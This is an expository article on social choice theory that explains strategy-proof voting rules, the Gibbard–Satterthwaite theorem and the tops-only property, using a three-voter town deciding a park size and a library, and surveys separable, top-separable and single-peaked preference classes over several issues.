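# Strategy-proofness and the tops-only property in multi-issue social choice

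## Strategy-proof rules and decisions on several issues

Social choice theory is the part of economics that studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one common decision, such as electing a candidate, admitting new members to a club or settling a council's budget. Preferences are private, so whoever runs the procedure has to rely on what the members report, and a member who foresees the result may do better by reporting something false. A procedure is strategy-proof if no member can ever gain in this way.

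Economists have repeatedly found that, under fairly broad conditions, a strategy-proof procedure can respond only to the favourite outcome in each member's ranking. They call this the tops-only property. It is especially useful when a decision has several parts, because the number of possible outcomes then grows very quickly and a full ranking soon becomes too long to write down.

### A town with a park and a library

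A town with three voters, Ana, Ben and Cora, has to choose the size of a new park (1, 2 or 3) and whether to build a library (0 for no, 1 for yes). An *alternative* is one complete outcome, such as (2, 1), a park of size 2 with a library. There are 3 × 2 = 6 alternatives.

Each separate matter is an *issue*, which many papers call a "component". The set of alternatives here is a *product set*, meaning it contains every combination of a position on one issue with a position on the other. With A¹ = {1, 2, 3} for the park and A² = {0, 1} for the library, the set of alternatives is A = A¹ × A². Each further issue adds another factor to the product. Chatterji and Zeng (2023) treat public spending on defence, education and health this way in *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models*. Lang's example in *Voting on combinatorial domains* is a local community deciding on a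 swimming pool and a tennis court. Barberà's example in *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives* is a club choosing new members from a list of candidates, where each candidate is one yes-or-no issue.

A *preference* is a ranking of all the alternatives from best to worst. Unless the text says otherwise, it is strict, meaning it has no ties. The alternative ranked first is the voter's *peak*. Six alternatives allow 6! = 720 rankings, and each alternative is the peak in 120 of them. For the club, ten candidates make 1,024 alternatives, and the number of possible rankings has 2,640 digits.

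### Rules and honest reports

The definitions below are standard; Panda, Pramanik and Saxena (2025), in *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship*, give nearly all of them in this form.

The *domain* is the set of preferences that a voter may have. It is unrestricted if it contains all 720 rankings. A domain is *minimally rich* if every alternative is the peak of at least one preference in it, so a minimally rich domain for the town needs at least six rankings. A *profile* lists one preference for each voter. On the unrestricted domain the town has 720³ profiles, about 373 million. A *rule*, or social choice function, assigns one alternative to every profile, and its *range* is the set of alternatives it assigns to at least one profile.

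A rule is *unanimous* if it selects alternative x whenever x is every voter's peak. It is a *dictatorship* if it selects the same voter's peak at every profile. Let f be the rule, Pᵢ voter i's true preference and P₋ᵢ the other voters' reports. The rule is *strategy-proof* if, for every voter i, every Pᵢ, every false report Pᵢ′ and every P₋ᵢ, the outcome f(Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ) is either the same as f(Pᵢ′, P₋ᵢ) or higher in the ranking Pᵢ. If this fails for some voter i, that voter can *manipulate* the rule.

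The Borda count fails it. This rule gives an alternative 5 points for each first place, 4 for each second place and so on down to 0 for a last place, and it selects the alternative with the most points. Suppose the true rankings are these:

- Ana: (3,1), (2,1), (3,0), (2,0), (1,1), (1,0)
- Ben: (2,1), (3,1), (2,0), (3,0), (1,1), (1,0)
- Cora: (1,0), (2,0), (1,1), (2,1), (3,0), (3,1)

If all three are honest, Ana's second choice, (2,1), wins with 11 points. Ana could instead report the ranking (3,1), (3,0), (1,1), (1,0), (2,1), (2,0), which moves both outcomes with a medium park to the bottom.

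| Alternative | Ana, honest | Ben | Cora | Total | Ana, false | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 5 | **9** |
| (2,1) | 4 | 5 | 2 | **11** | 1 | 8 |
| (3,0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| (2,0) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Her favourite, (3,1), now wins with 9 points against 8. Her false report still ranks (3,1) first and misstates only the order of the five alternatives below it.

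The same lie can hurt Ana. If Ben's ranking were instead (2,0), (1,0), (2,1), (1,1), (3,0), (3,1), an honest report would give (2,0), which she ranks fourth, and the false report would give (1,0), which she ranks last. So she needs to know a good deal about the others before she can lie safely. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (Yoshimura, 2026) measures voting rules by the number of other reports a voter must see before she can lie without risk. Strategy-proofness is stricter, because one profitable lie at one profile is enough to violate it. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2019) justifies this strictness by arguing that anyone who wants protection against manipulation should plan for the worst case, a manipulator with full information.

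Even a much cruder rule than Borda's, one that uses only the voters' peaks, can be manipulated. Yoshimura discusses a rule in which each voter names a single alternative, and the group adopts it if everyone names the same one and otherwise keeps a status quo. Suppose the status quo is (1,0), and Ben and Cora both name (2,1). If Ana names her true peak, (3,1), the town stays at (1,0), the outcome she likes least. If she names (2,1) instead, she gets her second choice.

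### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

That no voting system could rule out such behaviour was already a conjecture when Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved it for all but trivial systems that make no use of chance. Satterthwaite proved it independently and published his version in *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions* (1975). The theorem that carries both names is this:

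*Suppose that every ranking of the alternatives is admissible and that the range of a rule contains at least three alternatives. If the rule is strategy-proof, it is a dictatorship.*

If a rule's range leaves out some alternatives, "dictatorship" means that the outcome is always the dictator's best alternative within the range (Weymark 2004, *Strategy-Proofness and the Tops-Only Property*). In the town, only three of the rules that can produce each of the six outcomes at some profile are strategy-proof on the unrestricted domain: "Ana decides", "Ben decides" and "Cora decides".

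Many authors state the theorem for unanimous rules and don't mention the range. The two versions are equivalent on a minimally rich domain. A unanimous rule selects every alternative at some profile, because for each alternative there is a profile in which all voters have it as their peak. Conversely, suppose a strategy-proof rule selects x at some profile, and we change that profile, one voter at a time, into one where x is every voter's peak. If the outcome moved away from x when a voter's preference changed, a voter who truly had the new preference could get x by reporting the old one, which would violate strategy-proofness. So the outcome stays at x, and the rule is unanimous. Weymark lists this among the general properties of strategy-proof rules, and it also holds on restricted domains.

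The condition about three alternatives is essential. A constant rule, such as one that always selects (2,1), is strategy-proof because reports don't affect the outcome. Majority voting also works when the range has only two alternatives. If the town fixes the park at size 2 and holds a majority vote between (2,0) and (2,1), no voter can gain by voting against the one she prefers, even with all 720 rankings admissible. If the voters decide the size of the park as well, the range has at least three alternatives and the condition is met.

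### Restricting the domain

Allowing rules to use chance does little to avoid dictatorship. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) showed that if every ranking is admissible and each alternative is certain to win at some profile, the only strategy-proof rules are random dictatorships, which draw one voter with fixed probabilities and choose that voter's top alternative.

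The usual way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is to restrict the rankings voters may have. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019), in *Arrow on domain conditions*, describe this as a main line of research since the theorem. A strategy-proof rule must pass a test for every combination of a true preference, a false report and the reports of the other voters. Removing a ranking from the domain removes many of these tests, so a rule that fails on the full domain may pass on the smaller one.

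Which rankings are excluded matters more than how many. Four alternatives allow 24 rankings. If the alternatives stand in a line, as park sizes do, and each voter likes an alternative less the further it lies from her peak on either side, only 8 rankings remain. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. With an odd number of voters, majority voting over pairs of alternatives then selects the median of the peaks, and this rule is strategy-proof. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) traces this observation to the economist Duncan Black in 1948. If the same four alternatives instead lie on a circle, and each voter ranks them by starting at her peak and going round in one direction or the other, 8 rankings also remain. Yet Panda and colleagues cite this circular domain as one on which every unanimous, strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship.

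A restriction on preferences also has to be justified by the decision being made. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) objects that the designer of a rule has to know in advance which preferences are possible, which is often impractical. Single-peaked preferences are easy to justify for a single park, since a voter who wants size 1 will rarely prefer size 3 to size 2. With several issues, the designer also has to ask how a voter's wishes on one issue depend on the outcomes of the others.

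### One issue at a time

Suppose the town decides on the library by majority vote and on the park's size by a separate vote that doesn't depend on the library votes. Ana wants the library whatever the size of the park. If Ben and Cora vote the same way on the library, her vote changes nothing. If they split, her vote decides, and an honest yes gives her the outcome she prefers at every park size. So she can never gain by voting no, and she doesn't need to know anything about the park or the other voters to see this.

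Her honesty depends on the restriction. In 90 of the 720 rankings, the voter prefers having the library at all three park sizes, and in another 90 she prefers not having it at all three. In these 180 rankings, her view of the library does not depend on the park. In the other 540 it does, so the question "library, yes or no?" has no single honest answer. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) gives the example of a voter who wants ham on a pizza only if it also has pineapple, and who cannot know how to vote on the ham until she knows the result on the pineapple.

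Suppose now that Ana's peak in the town is (1,1), a small park with a library, but that she ranks (3,0) above (3,1) because she thinks the town cannot afford both a library and a park of size 3. Ben and Cora both want the largest park, but only Ben wants the library. The park vote gives size 3 whatever Ana does. If she votes for the library, in line with her peak, the outcome is (3,1). If she votes against it, the outcome is (3,0), which she prefers. Once the domain admits rankings like this one, a voter can manipulate issue-by-issue majority voting too.

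The library vote uses only which of two positions comes first in each ranking. The Borda count uses the whole ranking, and Ana exploited the part below her peak. Weymark concludes from the literature that a procedure "must ignore most of the information about individual preferences" if nobody is to gain by misreporting. The status quo rule shows that ignoring information does not by itself make a rule strategy-proof, but it does not show how much a strategy-proof rule has to ignore. For each of the six alternatives, 120 of the town's rankings have that alternative on top and differ only further down. How much of that difference can a strategy-proof rule use?

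## What the tops-only property says, and rules that lack it

A rule f has the *tops-only property* if it selects the same alternative at any two profiles between which no voter's peak changes. Formally, f(P) = f(P′) whenever r₁(Pᵢ) = r₁(Pᵢ′) for every voter i, where r₁(Pᵢ) is the peak of the ranking Pᵢ. For the town, such a rule consists of 6³ = 216 outcomes, one for each combination of three peaks, instead of one for each of the 373 million profiles. The three dictatorships are tops-only, and so is issue-by-issue majority voting if each voter votes for the positions in her peak. The Borda count is not, because Ana changed its outcome without changing her peak.

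### Peaks and tops on the range

*On Random Social Choice Functions with the Tops-only Property* (Chatterji and Zeng, 2018) defines the property in this way, by peaks among all alternatives. Weymark (2004) instead uses each voter's best alternative within the rule's range, the set of alternatives the rule can select. In his sense, a rule is tops-only if the outcome is the same at any two profiles where each voter's best alternative in the range is the same in both.

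The two definitions can differ when a rule never selects some alternatives. Suppose the town also has to decide on a swimming pool and a tennis court, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and has money for exactly one of them. It holds a majority vote between (1,0), the pool, and (0,1), the court. Ben's peak is (1,0) and Cora's is (0,1), so Ana's vote decides. Ana would like both, so her peak is (1,1). Her full ranking could be (1,1), (1,0), (0,1), (0,0) or (1,1), (0,1), (1,0), (0,0). In both rankings, she wants each facility whether or not the town builds the other. The town builds the pool if she has the first ranking and the court if she has the second, although all three voters' peaks are the same in both cases. Like any majority vote between two options, the rule is strategy-proof, but the peaks alone do not determine its outcome. The tops on the range do, because the outcome depends only on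 which of the two options each voter prefers.

The two definitions are the same if the range contains every alternative, as it does for every unanimous rule on a minimally rich domain. Weymark adds the case in which the range omits some alternatives but a voter's peak still determines her best alternative within it. Two profiles with the same peaks then also have the same tops on the range, so a rule that is tops-only in his sense is also tops-only in the sense of peaks. For example, if voters have single-peaked preferences over park sizes 1 to 5 and the rule can select only 2, 3 and 4, a voter with peak 1 likes 2 best within the range and a voter with peak 5 likes 4 best.

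A gap in the middle of the range breaks this link. Suppose a strategy-proof rule can select sizes 1 and 3 but not 2. If everyone ranks the sizes 2, 1, 3, the rule must select 1, because it is everyone's favorite size in the range. If everyone ranks them 2, 3, 1, the rule must select 3. The outcome changes even though every peak is at 2 in both cases. In his 2011 paper, Weymark uses this argument to prove the "only if" half of an equivalence: on the domain of all single-peaked preferences, a strategy-proof rule depends only on the peaks if and only if its range has no gaps.

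### Tops-only domains

Chatterji and Sen (2009), in *Tops-Only Domains*, call a domain *tops-only* if every unanimous, strategy-proof rule on it is tops-only. The unrestricted domain qualifies, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only dictatorships, which are tops-only. Without the unanimity requirement it would not qualify, because majority vote between (2,0) and (2,1) is strategy-proof but not tops-only, since a voter whose peak is (3,1) may prefer either option.

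A domain can also be tops-only for deterministic rules but not for rules that use chance. Chatterji and Zeng list 14 rankings of five alternatives, a₁ to a₅, on which every unanimous, strategy-proof deterministic rule is a dictatorship. They also construct a lottery rule for two voters on the same 14 rankings. It is strategy-proof in the sense that, for every number k, an honest report gives a voter's k best alternatives at least as high a total probability as any lie. At most profiles, the rule picks one of the two voters' peaks with equal probability. But when the first voter's peak is a₃ and the second's is a₅, the lottery depends on how the first voter ranks the alternatives below a₃. For one of the three rankings with a₃ on top, a₂ and a₃ get probability 1/4 each and a₅ gets 1/2. For the other two, a₁, a₃, a₄ and a₅ get 1/4 each.

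### A pair that changes places below the peak

Suppose a strategy-proof rule gives different outcomes at two profiles with the same peaks. If we turn the first profile into the second by changing one voter's ranking at a time, the outcome must change at some step, say from x to y. At that step, some voter i replaces a ranking Pᵢ with a ranking Pᵢ′ that has the same peak.

If Pᵢ is her true ranking, she could get y by reporting Pᵢ′, so strategy-proofness implies that Pᵢ ranks x above y. If Pᵢ′ is her true ranking, she could get x by reporting Pᵢ, so Pᵢ′ must rank y above x. The two rankings therefore order x and y differently, and neither alternative can be her peak, which is first in both rankings.

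Under the Borda count, Ana's lie moved the outcome from (2,1) to (3,1) without any such change of places, which is why it paid.

A violation of the tops-only property thus requires two admissible rankings that have the same peak but order some pair of lower alternatives differently. With single-peaked preferences over park sizes 1, 2 and 3, the only such rankings are 2, 1, 3 and 2, 3, 1, so the outcome would have to switch between 1 and 3, which lie on opposite sides of the voter's peak. Majority voting between sizes 1 and 3 can produce this switch. The existence of such rankings is not sufficient for a violation, though. On the unrestricted domain, any pair below the peak can appear in either order, yet every unanimous, strategy-proof rule is tops-only.

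### Unanimous rules that look below the peak

The voting rule for the pool and the court is not unanimous, because the town gets only one even if all three voters want both. Chatterji and Zeng give a unanimous rule that also lacks the tops-only property, on a domain with only three rankings of the alternatives a, b and c. From best to worst, the rankings are a c b, b a c and b c a. The table gives the outcome for two voters.

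| First voter's report | Second reports a c b | Second reports b a c | Second reports b c a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a c b | a | a | c |
| b a c | a | b | b |
| b c a | c | b | b |

A lie by the first voter moves the outcome up or down within a column, so it is enough to go through the columns.

- If the second voter reports a c b, the first voter can get a or c. A voter with the true ranking a c b gets a, her favourite. A voter with b a c gets a, which she prefers to c, and a voter with b c a gets c, which she prefers to a.
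- If the second voter reports b a c, the possible outcomes are a and b, and each type of voter gets her peak.
- If the second voter reports b c a, the possible outcomes are c and b. A voter with a c b gets c, which she ranks above b, and the other two types get b.

The table is symmetric, so the same holds for the second voter, and neither voter gains from any of the 36 possible lies. The rule is not tops-only, though, because b a c and b c a have the same peak but lead to different outcomes, a and c respectively, when the other voter reports a c b. The rule can select all three alternatives, so it also fails Weymark's version of the property.

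The rule relies on the ranking a c b, which places c above b. If a voter with this ranking instead ranked b above c, she would prefer b to the c she gets against a voter with the ranking b c a, and she could get b by reporting it as her peak. Chatterji and Zeng show that replacing a c b with a b c makes the domain tops-only.

Since c is nobody's peak, the domain is not minimally rich. Chatterji and Zeng (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains*, describe a rule for minimally rich domains on which all voters with some peak x agree on their second choice, y. One voter decides, except that if her peak is x, another voter chooses between x and y. Suppose that in the town everyone whose peak is (1,0) ranks (2,0) second, and that all rankings with other peaks are admissible, which leaves 624 of the 720 rankings. Ana decides, but if her peak is (1,0), Ben chooses between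 (1,0) and (2,0). Ana then gets one of her two best alternatives, and reporting a false peak would get her (2,0) at best. Ben cannot gain by misreporting either, because he only chooses between two alternatives. If his peak is (3,1), he may prefer either of them, so the peaks do not determine the outcome.

Chatterji and Zeng call such a rule an "almost dictatorship", and losing it would matter little. Another of their examples is a unanimous rule for two voters on nine rankings of four alternatives, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It treats the voters equally, in that swapping their reports never changes the outcome, a property known as *anonymity*. If the peaks differ, the outcome is usually *b*, as a compromise. However, a voter who reports the ranking with *a* on top and *d* second gets *d* instead of *b* when the other voter's peak is *d*. Similar exceptions favour a voter with peak *c* who ranks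 *a* second and a voter with peak *d* who ranks *c* second.

### Ties at the top

In all of these examples voters have strict rankings. If they may be indifferent between alternatives, even a dictatorship can lack the property, as Weymark points out. Suppose Ana is the dictator and likes (2,0) and (2,1) equally, and better than everything else. The rule can let Ben break the tie. If his peak is (3,1), he may still rank the two tied alternatives either way, so the outcome depends on more than the voters' peaks. Neither of them can gain by lying, because Ana always gets one of her best alternatives and Ben gets whichever of the two he prefers.

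The tie-break could even use Ana's ranking further down, for instance by selecting (2,1) if she prefers (3,1) to (3,0), and (2,0) otherwise. The flipped-pair argument does not rule this out, because with ties allowed it shows only that Ana finds x at least as good as y before the change, and y at least as good as x after it. Both are true if x and y are tied for first before and after the change. This is why Weymark derives the property only for preferences with a single best alternative on the range.

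### Assuming the property and deriving it

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considers procedures in which each voter submits only her peak, so he assumes the tops-only property from the start. For n voters with single-peaked preferences, he shows that the anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof procedures select the median of the n peaks and n − 1 fixed numbers. A rule is *efficient* if it never selects an alternative when there is another that every voter prefers. The theorem leaves open whether a rule that uses more than the peaks could meet the same conditions.

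Later work settled that question. Weymark notes that an efficient rule can select every alternative, so its range has no gaps. By his equivalence, such a rule is tops-only if it is strategy-proof. Moulin's list of anonymous, efficient, strategy-proof rules is therefore complete. Without efficiency, the tops-only assumption does exclude some strategy-proof rules, such as the majority vote between park sizes 1 and 3.

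The tops-only assumption matters more in other theorems. *On Domains That Admit Well-behaved Strategy-proof Social Choice Functions* (Chatterji, Sanver and Sen, 2010) considers an even number of voters and a domain that satisfies a richness condition. It proves that if the domain admits a rule that is anonymous, unanimous, strategy-proof and tops-only, the domain must be *semi-single-peaked*. In such a domain the alternatives lie on a line or a branching tree, and one of them is a threshold. A voter likes each alternative less than the one before as she moves from her peak towards the threshold. She ranks any alternative off this path below the alternative where its branch leaves the path.

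The theorem would be false without the words "tops-only". The domain with nine rankings is connected as the richness condition requires and has an anonymous, unanimous, strategy-proof rule for two voters, but it is not semi-single-peaked. Its tree has b at the centre, joined to the other three alternatives. If b is the threshold, a voter with peak a has to rank b above d, and one of the nine rankings violates this. Each of the other three possible thresholds also fails because of one of the nine rankings.

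Chatterji and Zeng also show that enlarging a single-peaked domain to a semi-single-peaked one leaves fewer anonymous, tops-only, strategy-proof rules, but allows new strategy-proof rules that use preferences below the peak. Suppose park sizes run from 1 to 5 and the threshold is 3. A voter with peak 1 may now rank size 5 above size 4, which single-peakedness forbids, while every voter with peak 5 still ranks size 4 second. A strategy-proof rule can therefore let Ana choose the size, except that Ben chooses between 4 and 5 when her peak is 5. Ben's choice can now depend on more than his peak. Anyone who assumed the tops-only property would miss these new rules.

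On a tops-only domain, by contrast, considering only tops-only rules excludes no unanimous, strategy-proof rule, as Chatterji and Zeng stress. Saporiti (2008), in *Strategy-Proofness and Single-Crossing*, therefore did not need to assume the property. He studies *single-crossing* preferences, which can be ordered so that the preferred alternative in any pair switches at most once. On the largest such domains, he finds that the anonymous, unanimous, strategy-proof rules select the median of the peaks and n − 1 fixed ballots, each at one end of the line. He obtains the tops-only property as a by-product.

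Researchers have not always been able to derive the tops-only property. Panda and colleagues study local strategy-proofness, a weaker condition that rules out only lies close to the true ranking. They want to show that every unanimous, locally strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship on domains with a particular kind of connection between neighbouring rankings. They could not prove that these rules are tops-only, so their theorem covers only the domains where they are. A proof for all the connected domains would give an exact description of the minimally rich domains on which local strategy-proofness and unanimity lead to dictatorship.

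## Kinds of preferences over combinations of issues

When a town decides several issues at once, the domain also determines how much a voter's preference on one issue may depend on the others. Issue-by-issue majority voting failed just because Ana wanted a library unless the park was large. Economists limit this dependence with a few classes of preferences. Below, "a P b" means that the ranking P places a above b.

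### Separable and lexicographic rankings

Write an alternative as (p, z), where p is the position on one issue and z lists the positions on all the others. A ranking P is *separable* if, for every issue, all positions p and q on it, and all z and z′,

(p, z) P (q, z) if and only if (p, z′) P (q, z′).

A voter with separable preferences has a fixed order of the positions on each issue, called her *marginal preference*. Ben's honest ranking under the Borda count, (2,1), (3,1), (2,0), (3,0), (1,1), (1,0), is separable. He ranks the park sizes 2, 3, 1 with or without a library, and he prefers having the library at every park size.

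The marginal preferences do not determine the whole ranking. Suppose a voter ranks the sizes 1, 2, 3 from best to worst and wants the library. Then (1,1) comes first and (3,0) last. In between, (2,1) must precede (3,1), and (1,0) must precede (2,0), which allows six orderings. But (2,1) must also precede (2,0), which rules out one of the six, so five rankings remain.

A separable ranking is *lexicographically separable* if the issues can be ordered by importance so that a P b whenever the voter prefers a's position on the most important issue where a and b differ. Ana's false ranking, (3,1), (3,0), (1,1), (1,0), (2,1), (2,0), has this form. The park matters most, with sizes ranked 3, 1, 2, and the library only breaks ties.

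Separability in this sense concerns one issue at a time. Suppose the town votes yes or no on a pool, a court and a library, in that order. A separable ranking may place (1,0,1) above (0,1,1) but (0,1,0) above (1,0,0). This voter wants each facility whatever happens to the other two, but she prefers the pool to the court if the library is built and the court to the pool if it isn't.

### Top-separable rankings

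Le Breton and Weymark introduced a weaker condition in 1999. A ranking P with peak x is *top-separable* if a P b whenever a and b differ on exactly one issue and a has x's position on that issue. The voter's ideal position on each issue is thus her best one whatever the positions on the other issues, but her order of the remaining positions may depend on them.

An example is the ranking (1,1), (1,0), (2,1), (3,1), (3,0), (2,0), from best to worst, where the first number is the size and the second is 1 if there is a library and 0 if not. This voter always likes size 1 best and always wants the library. Between sizes 2 and 3, she prefers size 2 if there is a library and size 3 if there is not, so her ranking is not separable.

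If Ana alone decides on the library and Ben alone on the park, Ana has no reason to lie as long as her ranking is top-separable, meaning that her ideal position on the library is best at every park size Ben might choose. Chatterji and Zeng (2019) prove in *Random mechanism design on multidimensional domains* that, on a minimally rich domain, all rules of this type, including lotteries over who decides what, are strategy-proof if and only if every admissible ranking is top-separable.

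### Positions on a line or a tree

Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti extended single-peakedness to several issues in 1993. Arrange the positions on each issue along a line that is the same for all voters. A ranking P with peak x is *multidimensional single-peaked* if, for any two different alternatives a and b,

a P b whenever, on every issue, a's position lies between x's and b's,

where "between" includes the two end positions. A voter with peak (1,1) must therefore rank (2,1) above both (3,1) and (3,0). She may rank (3,1) and (1,0) either way, because neither is on the way from her peak to the other.

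The ranking (2,1), (2,0), (1,1), (3,1), (3,0), (1,0) is multidimensional single-peaked but not separable. The voter prefers park size 1 to size 3 if there is a library, but size 3 to size 1 if there is not. Multidimensional single-peakedness permits this reversal because sizes 1 and 3 lie on opposite sides of her preferred size, 2.

Conversely, Ana's false ranking is separable but not multidimensional single-peaked, because it places size 1 above size 2, although size 2 lies between size 1 and her ideal size of 3. According to Chatterji and Zeng, a separable ranking is multidimensional single-peaked exactly when each of its marginal preferences is single-peaked. Her order 3, 1, 2 would be single-peaked if the sizes were arranged along the line in that order. Any single order of positions is single-peaked on some line, so single-peakedness is restrictive only because the same line must be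 used for every voter.

The positions may also form a tree, a network in which exactly one path joins any two positions. "Between" two positions then means "on the path that joins them", and a tree needs at least four positions to branch. Suppose the town must choose a library site from the centre C and three villages, N, E and W, each at the end of its own road from C. A voter who wants the library in N must rank C above E and W, but may rank E and W in either order. The tree allows 12 of the 24 possible orders of the sites, compared with 8 if the four sites stood along one road. If the town also chooses the size of the park, a voter with peak (2, N) must rank (2, C) above (3, E), because size 2 is on the path from 2 to 3 and C is on the path from N to E.

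Some sensible rankings belong to none of these classes. A voter who wants a library only with a large park might rank the alternatives, from best to worst, (3,1), (3,0), (2,0), (2,1), (1,0), (1,1). Her peak includes the library, yet she ranks (2,0) above (2,1), which violates top-separability.

### Inclusions and counts

Every separable ranking is top-separable, since its order of positions on each issue is fixed and the ideal position always stays on top. Every multidimensional single-peaked ranking is also top-separable, because if a and b differ on only one issue and a has the peak's position on it, then a lies between the peak and b and is ranked above b. The two examples above show that neither the separable nor the multidimensional single-peaked class contains the other.

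| Class | Park and library (720 rankings) | Two yes/no issues (24) | Three yes/no issues (40,320) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographically separable | 24 | 8 | 48 |
| Separable | 60 | 8 | 384 |
| Multidimensional single-peaked | 52 | 8 | 384 |
| Separable and single-peaked | 40 | 8 | 384 |
| Top-separable | 96 | 8 | 384 |

The 96 rankings can be counted by peak. If the peak is (1,1), top-separability puts (1,0) above (2,0) and (3,0), (2,1) above (2,0), and (3,1) above (3,0), so either (2,0) or (3,0) is last. If (3,0) is last, (2,1) and (1,0) must both be above (2,0), in either order, and (3,1) can go in any of four places among these three, which gives 8 rankings. Another 8 have (2,0) last, so this peak has 16. Each of the other five peaks also has 16 by the same argument, and 6 × 16 = 96.

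There are 6 orders of the park sizes, 2 orders of the library positions and 5 rankings for each pair of orders, so 60 rankings are separable. Only 4 of the 6 size orders are single-peaked, so 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 rankings are both separable and single-peaked. The two peaks with a park of size 2 allow all 16 top-separable rankings each, because no size lies between 2 and another size. The other four peaks allow only one order of the sizes, and so 5 rankings each. The total number of single-peaked rankings is therefore 2 × 16 + 4 × 5 = 52.

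Of the 96 top-separable rankings, 24 are neither separable nor single-peaked. Nearly seven in eight of the town's 720 rankings belong to none of the classes.

On two yes/no issues, the classes coincide. The peak comes first, its opposite comes last, and the two other alternatives can take either order, so there are 8 possible rankings, two for each of the four peaks. With any number of yes/no issues, the separable, top-separable and multidimensional single-peaked classes still coincide, as Chatterji and Zeng note, because a voter's ideal position on an issue determines her order of the two positions. The lexicographic class is strictly smaller when there are three or more issues.

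### Issues that vary continuously

If the town decides how much money to spend on each project, a position can be any number. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, study preferences of this kind. A preference with ideal point p is *star-shaped* if, for every x other than p and every λ strictly between 0 and 1,

p is better than λx + (1 − λ)p, which is better than x.

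Moving in a straight line towards the ideal point p is thus an improvement. If a star-shaped preference is also separable, moving towards p on one issue alone is an improvement too. Any utility function u(x) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₘ(xₘ) in which each vⱼ rises up to pⱼ and falls beyond it represents such a preference.

A preference is *quadratic* if a utility function of the form

u(x) = −Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ(xᵢ − pᵢ)(xⱼ − pⱼ)

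represents it, where the numbers aᵢⱼ form a symmetric, positive definite matrix, which makes u highest at p. Every quadratic preference is star-shaped. It is separable only if aᵢⱼ = 0 whenever i and j are different issues.

Suppose a voter would like to spend 4 million on the park and 2 million on the library, and her utility from spending x million on the park and y million on the library is −(x − 4)² − (y − 2)² − 2c(x − 4)(y − 2). If c = 0, she wants 4 million for the park however much the town spends on the library. If the town spends 4 million on the library, her best park budget falls to 3 million when c = ½ and rises to 5 million when c = −½. A positive c describes substitutes or a tight budget, and a negative c describes complements. In both cases the preference also fails top-separability, since her best park budget depends on the library budget.

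Border and Jordan point out that any quadratic preference becomes separable after a suitable change of coordinates. With c = ½, the voter's utility equals −¾s² − ¼d², where s is how far total spending is from her ideal of 6 million, and d is how far the park budget minus the library budget is from her ideal of 2 million. Her preferences are therefore separable over total spending and the difference between the two budgets. So whether preferences are separable depends on how the ballot describes the issues, but different voters may need different descriptions. If this voter cared twice as much about deviations in the park budget, her preferences over the total and the difference would not be separable.

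### How plausible the restrictions are

Separability is easiest to defend when the issues are mostly unrelated. It fails for complements, as with the voter who wants the library only beside a large park, and for substitutes. *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, a textbook chapter on referendums, gives the example of a college with more cars than parking spaces and two proposed remedies. A voter who thinks one remedy is enough may rank (1,0) first, (0,1) second, doing nothing third, and paying for both last. She wants the second remedy only if the first is not adopted. Chatterji and Zeng (2023) give a similar example of a club whose members may prefer appointing one candidate to appointing nobody, but not want to appoint all the candidates.

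The weaker classes do not help in these cases, because the remedies and the candidates are yes/no issues, where all three conditions are the same. When issues have more than two positions, top-separable and multidimensional single-peaked rankings allow some dependence, but only among positions other than the voter's ideal one. None of these classes suits a town that expects strong complements. Hybrid preferences, which a later section covers, lie between the multidimensional single-peaked and top-separable classes, so they exclude voters with strong complements too.

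A shared budget, which was why Ana gave up her library when the park was large, causes the same difficulty. If the town has to divide a fixed sum, separability has no meaning, because two divisions can't differ on only one issue. More for the park means less for something else. Star-shapedness still makes sense there, and *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) uses it. One of its example voters judges a division by adding up how far each item is from her ideal, and another considers only the item furthest from her ideal.

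Single-peakedness also requires the alternatives for each issue to lie on a line or tree that is the same for all voters. This is reasonable for park sizes and for sites along roads. But voters may rank architects' designs for the town library in any order, which single-peakedness rules out but separability allows.

### What "rich" means

Many theorems about these classes apply to "rich" domains. A theorem that every strategy-proof rule has a certain form holds only if the domain contains enough rankings that, under any other rule, some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting. The kind of ranking required varies from theorem to theorem.

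A domain's size alone is a poor guide to whether it is tops-only. If the town admits one ranking for each of the six peaks, every rule is tops-only, because a voter's peak determines her whole ranking. The unrestricted domain of 720 rankings is also tops-only, but the domain of 624 rankings that admits an almost dictatorship is not. Adding rankings can therefore destroy the tops-only property, and adding more can restore it, so a theorem about one class does not automatically hold for a smaller or larger one.

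For continuous problems, Weymark uses a version of minimal richness called regularity. A domain is *regular* if, for every alternative in the range or at its edge, it contains a continuous preference that ranks that alternative above all the others. Even a large domain can fail this condition. For example, if the alternatives are all lotteries over three prizes and voters may have any expected-utility preference, only the three lotteries that give one prize for certain can be a voter's unique favourite.

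Le Breton and Sen's condition for separable preferences requires, loosely, enough lexicographically separable rankings. By contrast, a "rich domain" in Chatterji and Zeng (2023) must be minimally rich, contain two separable rankings that are exact opposites, and have chains of small changes that connect its rankings. The domain of all 24 of the town's lexicographic rankings fails the chain requirement, because no such chain connects the ranking of a voter who puts the park first to that of one who puts the library first. A domain with few rankings can still be rich, and Chatterji and Zeng give an example with 30 on a three-by-two product like the town's.

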